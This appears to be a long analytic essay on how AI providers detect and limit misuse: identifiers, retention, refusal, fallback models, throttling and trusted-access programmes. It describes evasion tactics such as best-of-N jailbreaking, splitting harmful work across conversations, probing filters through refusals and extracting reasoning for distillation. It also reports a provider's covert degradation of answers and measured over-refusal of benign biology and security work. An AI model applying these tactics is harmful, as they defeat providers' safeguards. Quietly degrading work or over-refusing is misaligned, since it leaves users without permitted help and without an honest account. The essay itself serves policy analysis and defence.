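Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a deployer that adds a voice feature has to send the same string there separately. Without an account behind it, an identifier such as a session ID may last only until the visitor opens a new session. OpenAI advises deployers to make users register and log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. However, a leak would do more damage if identifiers were tied more firmly to real people.

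OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so if it blocks a microbiology student by mistake, she stays blocked under that identifier. The deployer could give her a new one, but to an outsider this would look much like a blocked user opening a new account, which deployers are supposed to prevent. It would help deployers to ask OpenAI in advance how to handle a mistaken block.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. A deployer whose users are mostly strangers takes a considerable risk by leaving them out, because the whole organisation can then lose access over a few people's misuse.

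### Misuse that shows only across conversations

Some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless or unsuccessful on their own. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that stops 99% of such requests will therefore probably fail against a patient attacker, but someone reading the log could recognise the attack after a few dozen refusals.

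Attackers can also split their work across conversations. They might ask for a script that copies files from an office network in one, a script that encrypts a disk in another, and a polite letter about payment in a third. Each has innocent uses, but together they could be part of a data extortion campaign. Anthropic says that its classifiers can detect such campaigns, and espionage by states, only when they can analyze many requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials, where the account is genuine and only a change in behaviour reveals the theft.

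People in distress can also reveal a danger gradually, without any intention to deceive. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations. If someone says on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner and asks on Thursday how to find a person's address, the question looks ordinary on its own. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then withhold details, calm the conversation or direct the user towards help.

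In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still failed. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more for graduated enforcement. An inaccurate summary may make ChatGPT needlessly careful with someone, which does little harm, but it would be a bad basis for a strike. OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to improve answers, and so far they cover only self-harm and harm to others. It says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where it would be more tempting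 to use the summaries as evidence.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they handle other people's confidential information. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers, who become responsible for making their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report such material.

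Zero data retention (ZDR) makes enforcement much harder. The provider may still get an alert from a classifier, but reviewers cannot read the conversation to check whether the alert was right. If the provider discovers a new attack method in June, it cannot search May's traffic to find out who used it.

Checks on each request fill part of the gap. Anthropic also applies its real-time classifiers to ZDR traffic, and Microsoft may run automated reviews when a customer sends a prompt, then limit access if the reviews indicate severe or recurring abuse. These checks can stop a dangerous answer, but they are much less useful against the extortionist whose three conversations look innocent.

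Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was not enough for its strongest models and made 30-day retention a condition of using them, even for business customers who had ZDR. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept. On September 1, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use ZDR with Fable 5 and 5.1 for the time being. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal. Thirty-day retention remains the default, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse.

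OpenAI had proposed a different solution two weeks earlier. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets software look for patterns across related conversations while OpenAI's staff see none of the text. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes the mechanics. When a classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored. When the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the alert's type and severity. Customers can investigate using their own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal. According to Convective, the rollout began on September 22.

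So the retention period still applies, but the customer now holds the data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He says the dispute is over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can store the data in the customer's cloud and send flags to the customer's staff.

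This arrangement works well when an honest company has a dishonest employee or a stolen password, because the company wants to find the culprit. It works less well when the company itself is the culprit, because the suspect then holds the evidence. OpenAI can still act on the alert, but without reading anything it risks punishing an innocent company or believing a guilty one. OpenAI has kept a stronger option, Safety Retention, for such cases.

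The privacy promise also has to be believable. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not test the central claim until OpenAI published the technical details. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and remote attestation (a way to prove from a distance which software a machine is running) can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems.

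### The privacy objection

People tell AI models things they have told nobody else. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), writes that AI accounts may become some of the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have, and compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer. A provider that logs these conversations gains access to what users disclose in them.

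Logging may deter people from asking sensitive questions, and those with the most to lose are often those who most need an answer. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may not ask how to disable the tracker on her phone if she suspects that someone is keeping a record. A man with frightening thoughts may not ask whether he is dangerous. A provider cannot see this chilling effect in its own data, because its logs don't include questions that people decided not to ask, but there is evidence of it elsewhere. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the American government. The effect of a company's logs could well be smaller, since those readers had a government to fear, but AI users also reveal far more than which article they opened.

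Retention rules can make this worse. Anthropic keeps a chat longer if a classifier flags it, and questions about poison, weapons or suicide are more likely to be flagged whoever asks them. If most flags are false, most of the text in the two-year archive comes from people who did nothing wrong. Thieves can steal that archive and courts can demand it. A determined criminal can avoid logging by running an openly available model on his own computer, much as French file-sharers moved to channels the authorities did not monitor.

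Protection is also unequal. A bank can negotiate for ZDR, but The Next Web notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Private Safety Processing does not cover them either. When a provider sends flags to the customer instead of reading the text itself, employees may gain privacy from the provider but lose it from their employer.

Defenders of logging reply that enforcement without it is often cruder. A provider that cannot tell users apart may cut off a whole organisation, and one that has deleted the evidence cannot correct its mistakes. Logs also protect customers, since a business whose credentials have been stolen may learn of the theft only because someone noticed unusual activity. These arguments strongly support keeping some record for a short time, but they give much weaker support for keeping text for two years because of an automated flag.

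Another reply is that software does nearly all the reading. That eases worries about embarrassment and snooping employees, but it does little for people who fear losing their account or being reported to the police, because software can lead to either. They need to know what the provider will do when software flags something, and above all that asking about a frightening subject will not count against them.

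The objection therefore applies most strongly to flagged conversations. A provider could address much of it by having a person check each flag before the longer retention period begins, and by promptly deleting the text if the flag is false. Anthropic does not state on its retention pages whether it removes a chat from the archive early once a reviewer clears it. Checking flags would take reviewers' time, and a provider with too few reviewers could instead let unreviewed flags expire with the ordinary logs, except where the suspected harm is extreme.

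## Acting on a single request: redaction, refusal, delay and weaker models

A provider can stop a dangerous answer without knowing who asked for it, so redaction, refusal, delay and switching to a weaker model work even on anonymous visitors, stolen accounts and customers whose conversations the provider has promised not to store. These measures also take effect before the user gets what they want, while a ban often comes too late. Their main weakness is that the user can try again and may have learned something from the first attempt.

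### Redaction and refusal

Redaction suits questions that have a harmless part and a harmful part. In its rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic treats high-level descriptions of hacking as benign but blocks requests to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A deployer could likewise give the general explanation and withhold the exploit. That may be enough for the man with the server if he is a locked-out administrator, but a hired tester would still need the exploit.

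Redaction can, however, show a malicious user which piece he is missing. If an answer describes five steps and omits the third, he can search for the third elsewhere or ask for it later in a more innocent form. Hiding the gap would be worse for everyone else, because someone who unknowingly follows incomplete instructions may waste a day or get hurt. A short note that something is missing seems worth the small hint it gives an attacker.

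Refusal withholds the whole answer. It can come from the model, which its developer has trained to decline some requests, or from a separate classifier that blocks the model's response. An innocent user loses the harmless part of the answer too, but knows the request was refused. An attacker can use each refusal as a yes-or-no signal to test one rewording after another. Anthropic's API also returns the policy area that triggered the classifier and a short explanation, which gives an attacker slightly more information. Honest developers need this information to tell a blocked request from a fault in their own software.

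Anthropic charges for some refusals to make probing more expensive. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it bills for prompts blocked before any output by its filters for biology, frontier AI model development or distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It chose these areas because its false positive rates are lowest there, and it does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. At $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a thousand blocked prompts of 400 tokens each cost $4. This might matter to someone running a huge automated attack with long prompts, but it won't stop one patient person, and biologists whose prompts are wrongly blocked also have to pay.

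### Holding back a streamed answer

AI models usually stream their answers, showing users the words as the model produces them. A classifier that checks the text during streaming can stop a dangerous answer only after the user has seen the beginning, so stopping it achieves little if the dangerous detail comes early.

OpenAI avoids this leak by delaying streaming for suspicious requests until the answer passes extra checks. If the answer fails, the request stops and the user sees none of it. OpenAI describes the delay as an initial, lower-consequence step and suggests that deployers show a loading spinner during the wait.

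When a flagged request is delayed for a second check, a false alarm only makes an innocent user wait. A person at a keyboard may hardly notice a few seconds, but an agent that calls the model 200 times during a task would lose ten minutes to a three-second delay on each call. The delay reveals little to a guilty user because models are slow for many other reasons, although someone who timed thousands of prompts might work out which ones trigger a check. Delay is therefore a good response to a weak flag if the second check is better than the first, since a similar classifier would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

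### Falling back to a weaker model

Falling back to a weaker model removes only the capabilities that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. It works best when only the stronger model can give dangerous help and the weaker one is still good enough for most innocent purposes. If the weaker model can give the same dangerous help, fallback won't block it unless that model has its own safeguards.

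Anthropic made fallback to a weaker model the main safeguard on Fable 5. It had judged models of this class too dangerous for general release because of their hacking ability, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, is available only to vetted partners. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). Anthropic argued that users have a far better experience with an answer from Opus than with a refusal from Fable.

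In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the filter may trigger again immediately because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

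Developers who use the API get a refusal by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they have to build the fallback to Opus into their own software or opt in to Anthropic's version. If a deployer does neither, its users get no answer to a question that Opus would have answered in Anthropic's app.

When a provider visibly switches a request to a weaker model, a user who intends misuse can tell he has been flagged, much as he could from a refusal, but he also gets some help. This is acceptable only if the provider is willing to give such a user the weaker model's answer.

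### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with deliberately cautious filters. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The filters also seemed hard to defeat. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

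Security researchers complained immediately. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, found that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, reported that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that references to CVEs, the standard catalogue numbers for known software flaws, frequently sent his team's defensive work to Opus. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a similar problem in biology, where asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

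Anthropic's figure of about 5% is the share of all sessions with a fallback, whether or not the fallback was justified. It is an average over all users, including the many who never ask about security or biology. The same practitioner took it to be the false positive rate, and said his own tests showed a much higher rate.

Fallback and refusal rates varied widely across the independent tests collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35%. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question.

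Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, which hid a drop from 93.18% to 55.56% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Fable 5 then became unavailable for over two weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

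Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

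That trade seems to bring little security benefit, because a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The new classifier left ordinary programmers worse off, though it may have helped convince the government that Anthropic could close a known gap.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology filter, which blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulting experts inside and outside the company and specifying in detail which harmless uses to allow. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in testing. Users should now get Fable's answers to most questions about symptoms,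 lab results and school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with narrower cybersecurity filters. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and exploit writing still go to Opus.

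| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad filters | No fallback in over 95% of sessions |
| July 1 | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases; more harmless coding flagged, no figure |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing |
| September 1 | Narrower cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

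These improvements are probably real, but the percentages should be read with caution. Part of the 60% comes from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it previously restricted. The baseline is Fable 5's earlier safeguards, but Anthropic does not say whether it means those of June 9 or the stricter ones of July 1.

Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general in August, but to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine in September. A virologist may therefore have noticed no improvement.

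Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish how many the classifier missed before or after the change. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction in fallbacks came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

### The safety margin

Many of the wrongly blocked requests were no accident. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

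- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and exploit development. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
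- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates. The classifiers should allow it, and Anthropic expects that they will sometimes fail to.

The safety margin consists of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless. Most are in the low-risk group, and some are in the benign one. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

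An invented example shows why a provider would accept more false positives. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. Of 100 harmful requests, 90 score above 70 and 99 score above 50. Of 10,000 innocent questions about security, 100 score above 70 and 1,500 score above 50. If the provider lowers its cut-off from 70 to 50, the same classifier blocks nine more harmful requests and 1,400 more innocent ones. The provider accepts the extra false positives in order to miss one harmful request in 100 instead of ten.

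The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get the model to do one thing just beyond what the filter allows. If the filter starts blocking well before requests become harmful, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it still produces only harmless output. Anthropic says the technique from the Amazon report is of this kind. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its finding that weaker models could do the same work supports it.

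Whether a wide margin is justified depends on what the nine extra requests could do and what happens to the 1,400 people. The case is strongest in biology, where one successful request might contribute to a catastrophe and a student who gets an answer from Opus instead loses little. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative was to withhold the model for weeks or months while it refined the filter, which would have kept it from everyone, including programmers.

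The case for a wide safety margin is weaker in cybersecurity. The people most often blocked include those who repair systems, so a false positive can leave a real flaw unfixed. Attackers can also get much of the low-risk help from competitors' models, so blocking it does little good. A wide margin still makes sense for abilities that only the newest model has.

A margin should shrink as the classifier improves. In the invented example, a better classifier might catch the same 99 harmful requests while blocking only 300 innocent ones. Some errors will remain however good the classifier is, because a penetration test differs from a burglary in having the owner's permission, which the text of a request cannot prove. Users who have permission but are still blocked need trusted access, where the provider checks who they are and then relaxes the filter.

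### The dispute over invisible limits

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well, rather than hand them to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison, reproduces the passage of the system card in which Anthropic disclosed this.

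The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. It explained why it hid the restriction in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives.

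The argument has some force, because a user who sees a notice can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To prevent this, the filter has to catch similar wordings too, and some of those will come from innocent people. If the user sees only a mediocre answer, he does not know whether he hit a filter, so he cannot use the answer to guide his next attempt.

However, a hidden restriction also leaves innocent users unaware of it. An engineer who gets poor training code may spend days looking for her own mistake, when with a visible fallback she would have known to use another tool. She cannot complain about a restriction she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would also have learned less about its false positives.

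Outside evaluators would have had a similar problem. Vals AI could publish two scores because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused. If the model silently does worse on some questions, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its provider has restricted it.

Many critics objected to the motive as well as the secrecy, and Sharon Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power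 without stopping the advance.

On the evening after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making the wrong trade-off and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

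By September, Anthropic listed the filter for frontier model development among its filters with the lowest false positive rates. It gave no figures, but the listing suggests that a visible filter can be fairly narrow if the developer has a few months to work on it. Anthropic's argument for secrecy therefore depended mainly on launching in June instead of waiting until the filter was narrower.

Hidden degradation also works poorly as a step in graduated enforcement, because it cannot teach users a rule they do not know or deter people who are unaware of it. Once people know it exists, they have reason to distrust any weak answer, including the vast majority that the provider has not altered. A provider can protect its filters with less damage by telling users that a safeguard was triggered and which broad area it concerns, without revealing exactly what triggered it.

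### When a blocked request should count against the account

The system already records refusals and fallbacks, but treating each one as a strike would suspend many ordinary users, as Fable 5's launch figures illustrate. Suppose a provider suspends anyone with at least three fallbacks in a month, and an ordinary user has 20 sessions a month, each with a 5% chance of a fallback. If the chances are independent, about one in 13 ordinary users would lose access each month. A researcher with the same number of sessions, whose work triggers the filter in 35% of them, would have a 99% chance of suspension.

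A wide safety margin makes this especially unfair. A provider that blocks requests it believes are probably harmless cannot use those blocks as evidence of bad intent. It needs a stricter standard for strikes than for blocks. In the invented example, the company might block every request that scores above 50, send only those above 90 to a reviewer, and record a strike only if the reviewer confirms a violation.

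Several kinds of block should not count against the user. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and notes from earlier conversations, so a web page the user has never seen can cause a fallback. A flagged message can also set off the filter again each time the user returns to Fable 5 in the same conversation, which makes one event look like several. A delayed answer that passes OpenAI's second check should not count either, because the check has cleared it.

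One reworded retry after a block is normal for an honest user, because Anthropic advises blocked users to edit their message and try again. Forty retries that seek the same thing and change only how the request is disguised are much stronger evidence of an attack, even if they all fail.

Some requests should prompt a reviewer to look at the account immediately, even the first time. Someone who asks for ransomware to use against a named hospital has shown what he wants to do, and he is still a threat after the filter blocks his request.

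The man with the server falls between these extremes. His first refused question should not count, and neither should the second, since he may only have been trying to explain himself. Pasting in the server's address after two refusals justifies having a reviewer read the conversation and ask whether he has permission, but it does not yet justify a strike, because an authorised tester would have pasted in the same address.

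## Throttling and conditional access

A reviewer may not reach the case of the man with the server for a day or two. Until then, the company can slow his account, remove his access to one model or tool, or ask him to verify his identity before it helps further. A real administrator could tolerate any of these more easily than a suspension.

### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists limits on requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and a customer has to stop at whichever limit they reach first. With a limit of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, 20 very short requests reach the request limit even though they use few tokens. Counting tokens as well closes a loophole, because someone with only a request limit could ask for a hundred phishing emails in one request.

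A common way to enforce a limit is the token-bucket rule. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, which here are permits to make a request, not pieces of text. Each request uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system rejects or delays further requests.

Suppose the coding assistant gives the man a bucket of 20 permits and adds one every three minutes. If he types a message a minute, a full bucket lasts him half an hour. A script that sends 1,000 requests an hour empties the bucket in just over a minute, and after that it gets only 20 an hour. The size of the bucket determines how long a burst can last, while the refill rate determines how much the user can do over several days. To slow scripts without bothering people, a company should combine a fairly large bucket with a slow refill.

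### Limits for load and limits for suspicion

Most rate limits are unrelated to misuse. OpenAI uses them to share out its computing capacity and, according to its *How to handle rate limits*, raises them automatically as customers use more and pay their bills. *OpenAI API rate limits*, a guide by the vendor Respan, lists the limits for a new organisation as 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute on the flagship models. After $500 in credit purchases, these rise to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute.

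At those limits, a misuser who needs 10,000 calls of 1,000 tokens each could make them in ten minutes as a new customer, or in 40 seconds after spending the $500. Load limits therefore do little to hinder misuse, and they are loosest for the customers who spend most, including well-funded criminals.

A limit imposed on suspicion applies to one account because of what it has done, and should end when the account is no longer under suspicion. OpenAI slows suspicious accounts on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, by running extra checks. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may check every request from that account to those models, whatever the subject. This extra checking is temporary but has no fixed length, because new risky activity extends it. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with Luna, a faster and less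 capable model without the extra checks.

These checks slow someone working step by step much as a throttle does. They do less to slow a script that sends hundreds of requests in parallel, because the requests can all wait at the same time. To limit volume, the provider also has to cap the number of requests.

### What throttling buys

Suppose the misuser needs 10,000 calls and the provider cuts his limit from 1,000 an hour to 20. The job now takes 500 hours, or almost three weeks, instead of 10 hours. If a reviewer reaches the case after three days, the misuser has made about 1,440 calls, or 14% of what he needs, whereas at the old rate he would already have finished.

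The extra time helps only if someone uses it to review the account, because an account that stays throttled without a review will still finish the job in the third week. Each throttle should therefore have a deadline for that review.

Throttling works best against misuse that needs many calls, such as distillation or scanning thousands of addresses for weak servers. It also slows a best-of-N attacker, who tries many variations of a prompt. Sending 300 variations takes 18 minutes at 1,000 requests an hour, but 15 hours at 20 an hour. Throttling doesn't stop someone who needs only one harmful answer, such as a missing step in making a poison, so the provider has to rely on blocking that answer.

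Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. If each account is limited to 20 requests an hour, fifty accounts restore the original 1,000, and the resale network Anthropic described, with more than 20,000 accounts, could make more than 400,000. They can move some of the work to another company's model too. Respan recommends that honest customers with heavy traffic keep a second provider ready behind a gateway, and a throttled misuser can do the same.

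Volume matters more now that people use models as automated agents. Ansari argues that capability increasingly comes from how people run a model after training, such as by sampling many answers or putting a modest model in a loop with tools and memory. Both methods take a lot of computation, and usually many calls, so limiting calls also limits what the user can achieve. An agent that needs 200 calls for a task would take about nine hours under the 20-an-hour limit, even starting with a full bucket. The man with the server could still ask how password checks work, but he could not have an agent try thousands of ways into the machine.

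### How throttling misfires

Agents have also made heavy use common. A company using an agent to rewrite old code overnight may send more requests than most attackers do. A high volume of requests on a risky subject isn't much better evidence of misuse, because a security team sends many cybersecurity requests every working day, and some will look dangerous. If such a team triggers OpenAI's account-level checks, its routine programming slows down too.

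Throttling a shared account can affect people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* says that the company's rate limits apply to organisations and projects, not individual users. Cutting an organisation's limit because of one employee's misuse would therefore slow everyone else, unless safety identifiers let the provider single out that employee.

A throttled customer may not realise they are under suspicion. OpenAI's API returns error code 429 when a customer exceeds a rate limit, and Respan notes that it returns the same code when an account has run out of credit. If a provider also used that code for limits imposed on suspicion of misuse, an honest developer might buy more credit or spend a day looking for a fault. Her software might resend each failed request automatically, and she might open a second account to see whether the first is broken.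 Both would look to the provider like attempts to get round the limit.

A separate error code would avoid much of this confusion. The message could explain that the limit is a safety measure, when it ends and how to ask for a review. Attackers would learn that they are under suspicion, but they would notice a fifty-fold slowdown anyway.

### Taking away one model or tool

A throttle slows everything the user does, even if only one ability is dangerous. A selective restriction removes that ability and leaves the rest of the service open. For example, the company could switch off the coding assistant's tool for connecting to other machines and still let the assistant help the man with his spreadsheet. Like a fallback, this works only if he can't do the same damage with what remains. The company also has to know which ability is the problem, and that may be unclear after one ambiguous conversation.

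OpenAI applies this kind of restriction to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to these models from one user, or from the whole organisation if its requests don't include safety identifiers. Further requests then return the error code cyber_policy. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

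The restriction lasts seven days, and customers who think it is a mistake and need access sooner can contact support. Researchers could probably wait a week, but a security team dealing with a break-in might need the model within the hour. OpenAI does not state how quickly support handles these appeals. It promises human review and warnings before it restricts a single user, but doesn't mention either for a whole organisation, where a mistake would affect far more people.

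A provider can also withhold a feature from accounts it doesn't yet know. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, because distillers had used such edits to extract that thinking. Existing accounts still have the feature but will lose it with future models. Anthropic expects this extension to affect only a few customers' software. Restricting new accounts first limits what a distiller gains by replacing a banned account, though distillers with existing accounts can still use the feature for now.

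### Asking for identity or purpose

Verification gives suspected users a way to clear themselves. The provider withholds a risky ability until users show who they are or why they need it. Honest people lose some time and privacy, while criminals have to reveal themselves, lie convincingly or go elsewhere. Verification also makes returning users easier to recognise, which helps the provider apply any penalty that depends on a user's history.

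To check whether the man has permission to attack the server, the company could ask him to add a short code to the public records of the server's internet domain. A locked-out administrator can often still do this, and a hired tester could ask the owner to do it, but an outsider normally can't. The code is better evidence of permission than a passport, which only shows who he is, and asking for it is much less intrusive.

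OpenAI and Anthropic have built larger programmes, which users apply to join. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they defend systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and its main tiers are Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The table shows who could apply to each in late 2026.

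| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
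| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing power grids and other critical systems, for up to 25 users |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks individuals' identity and requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a device that proves the right person is signing in. The key helps prevent a thief from taking over a vetted account and getting its looser safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

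Anthropic and OpenAI continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention unless they already have an exemption for its strongest models. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks still apply to GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted organisations can use.

The biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. They must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Businesses and American university laboratories can apply separately for specialised biology models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

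Anthropic has worked with the US government on its own programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports the first enrolments. Biologists and chemists who are not enrolled remain limited to Opus. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology through its verification programmes.

### Who is left out

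Independent researchers can get only the lowest cybersecurity tier from either company, and neither tier covers exploit development. Daybreak Blue also keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent biologists have even fewer options, because OpenAI's biology programmes require an institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

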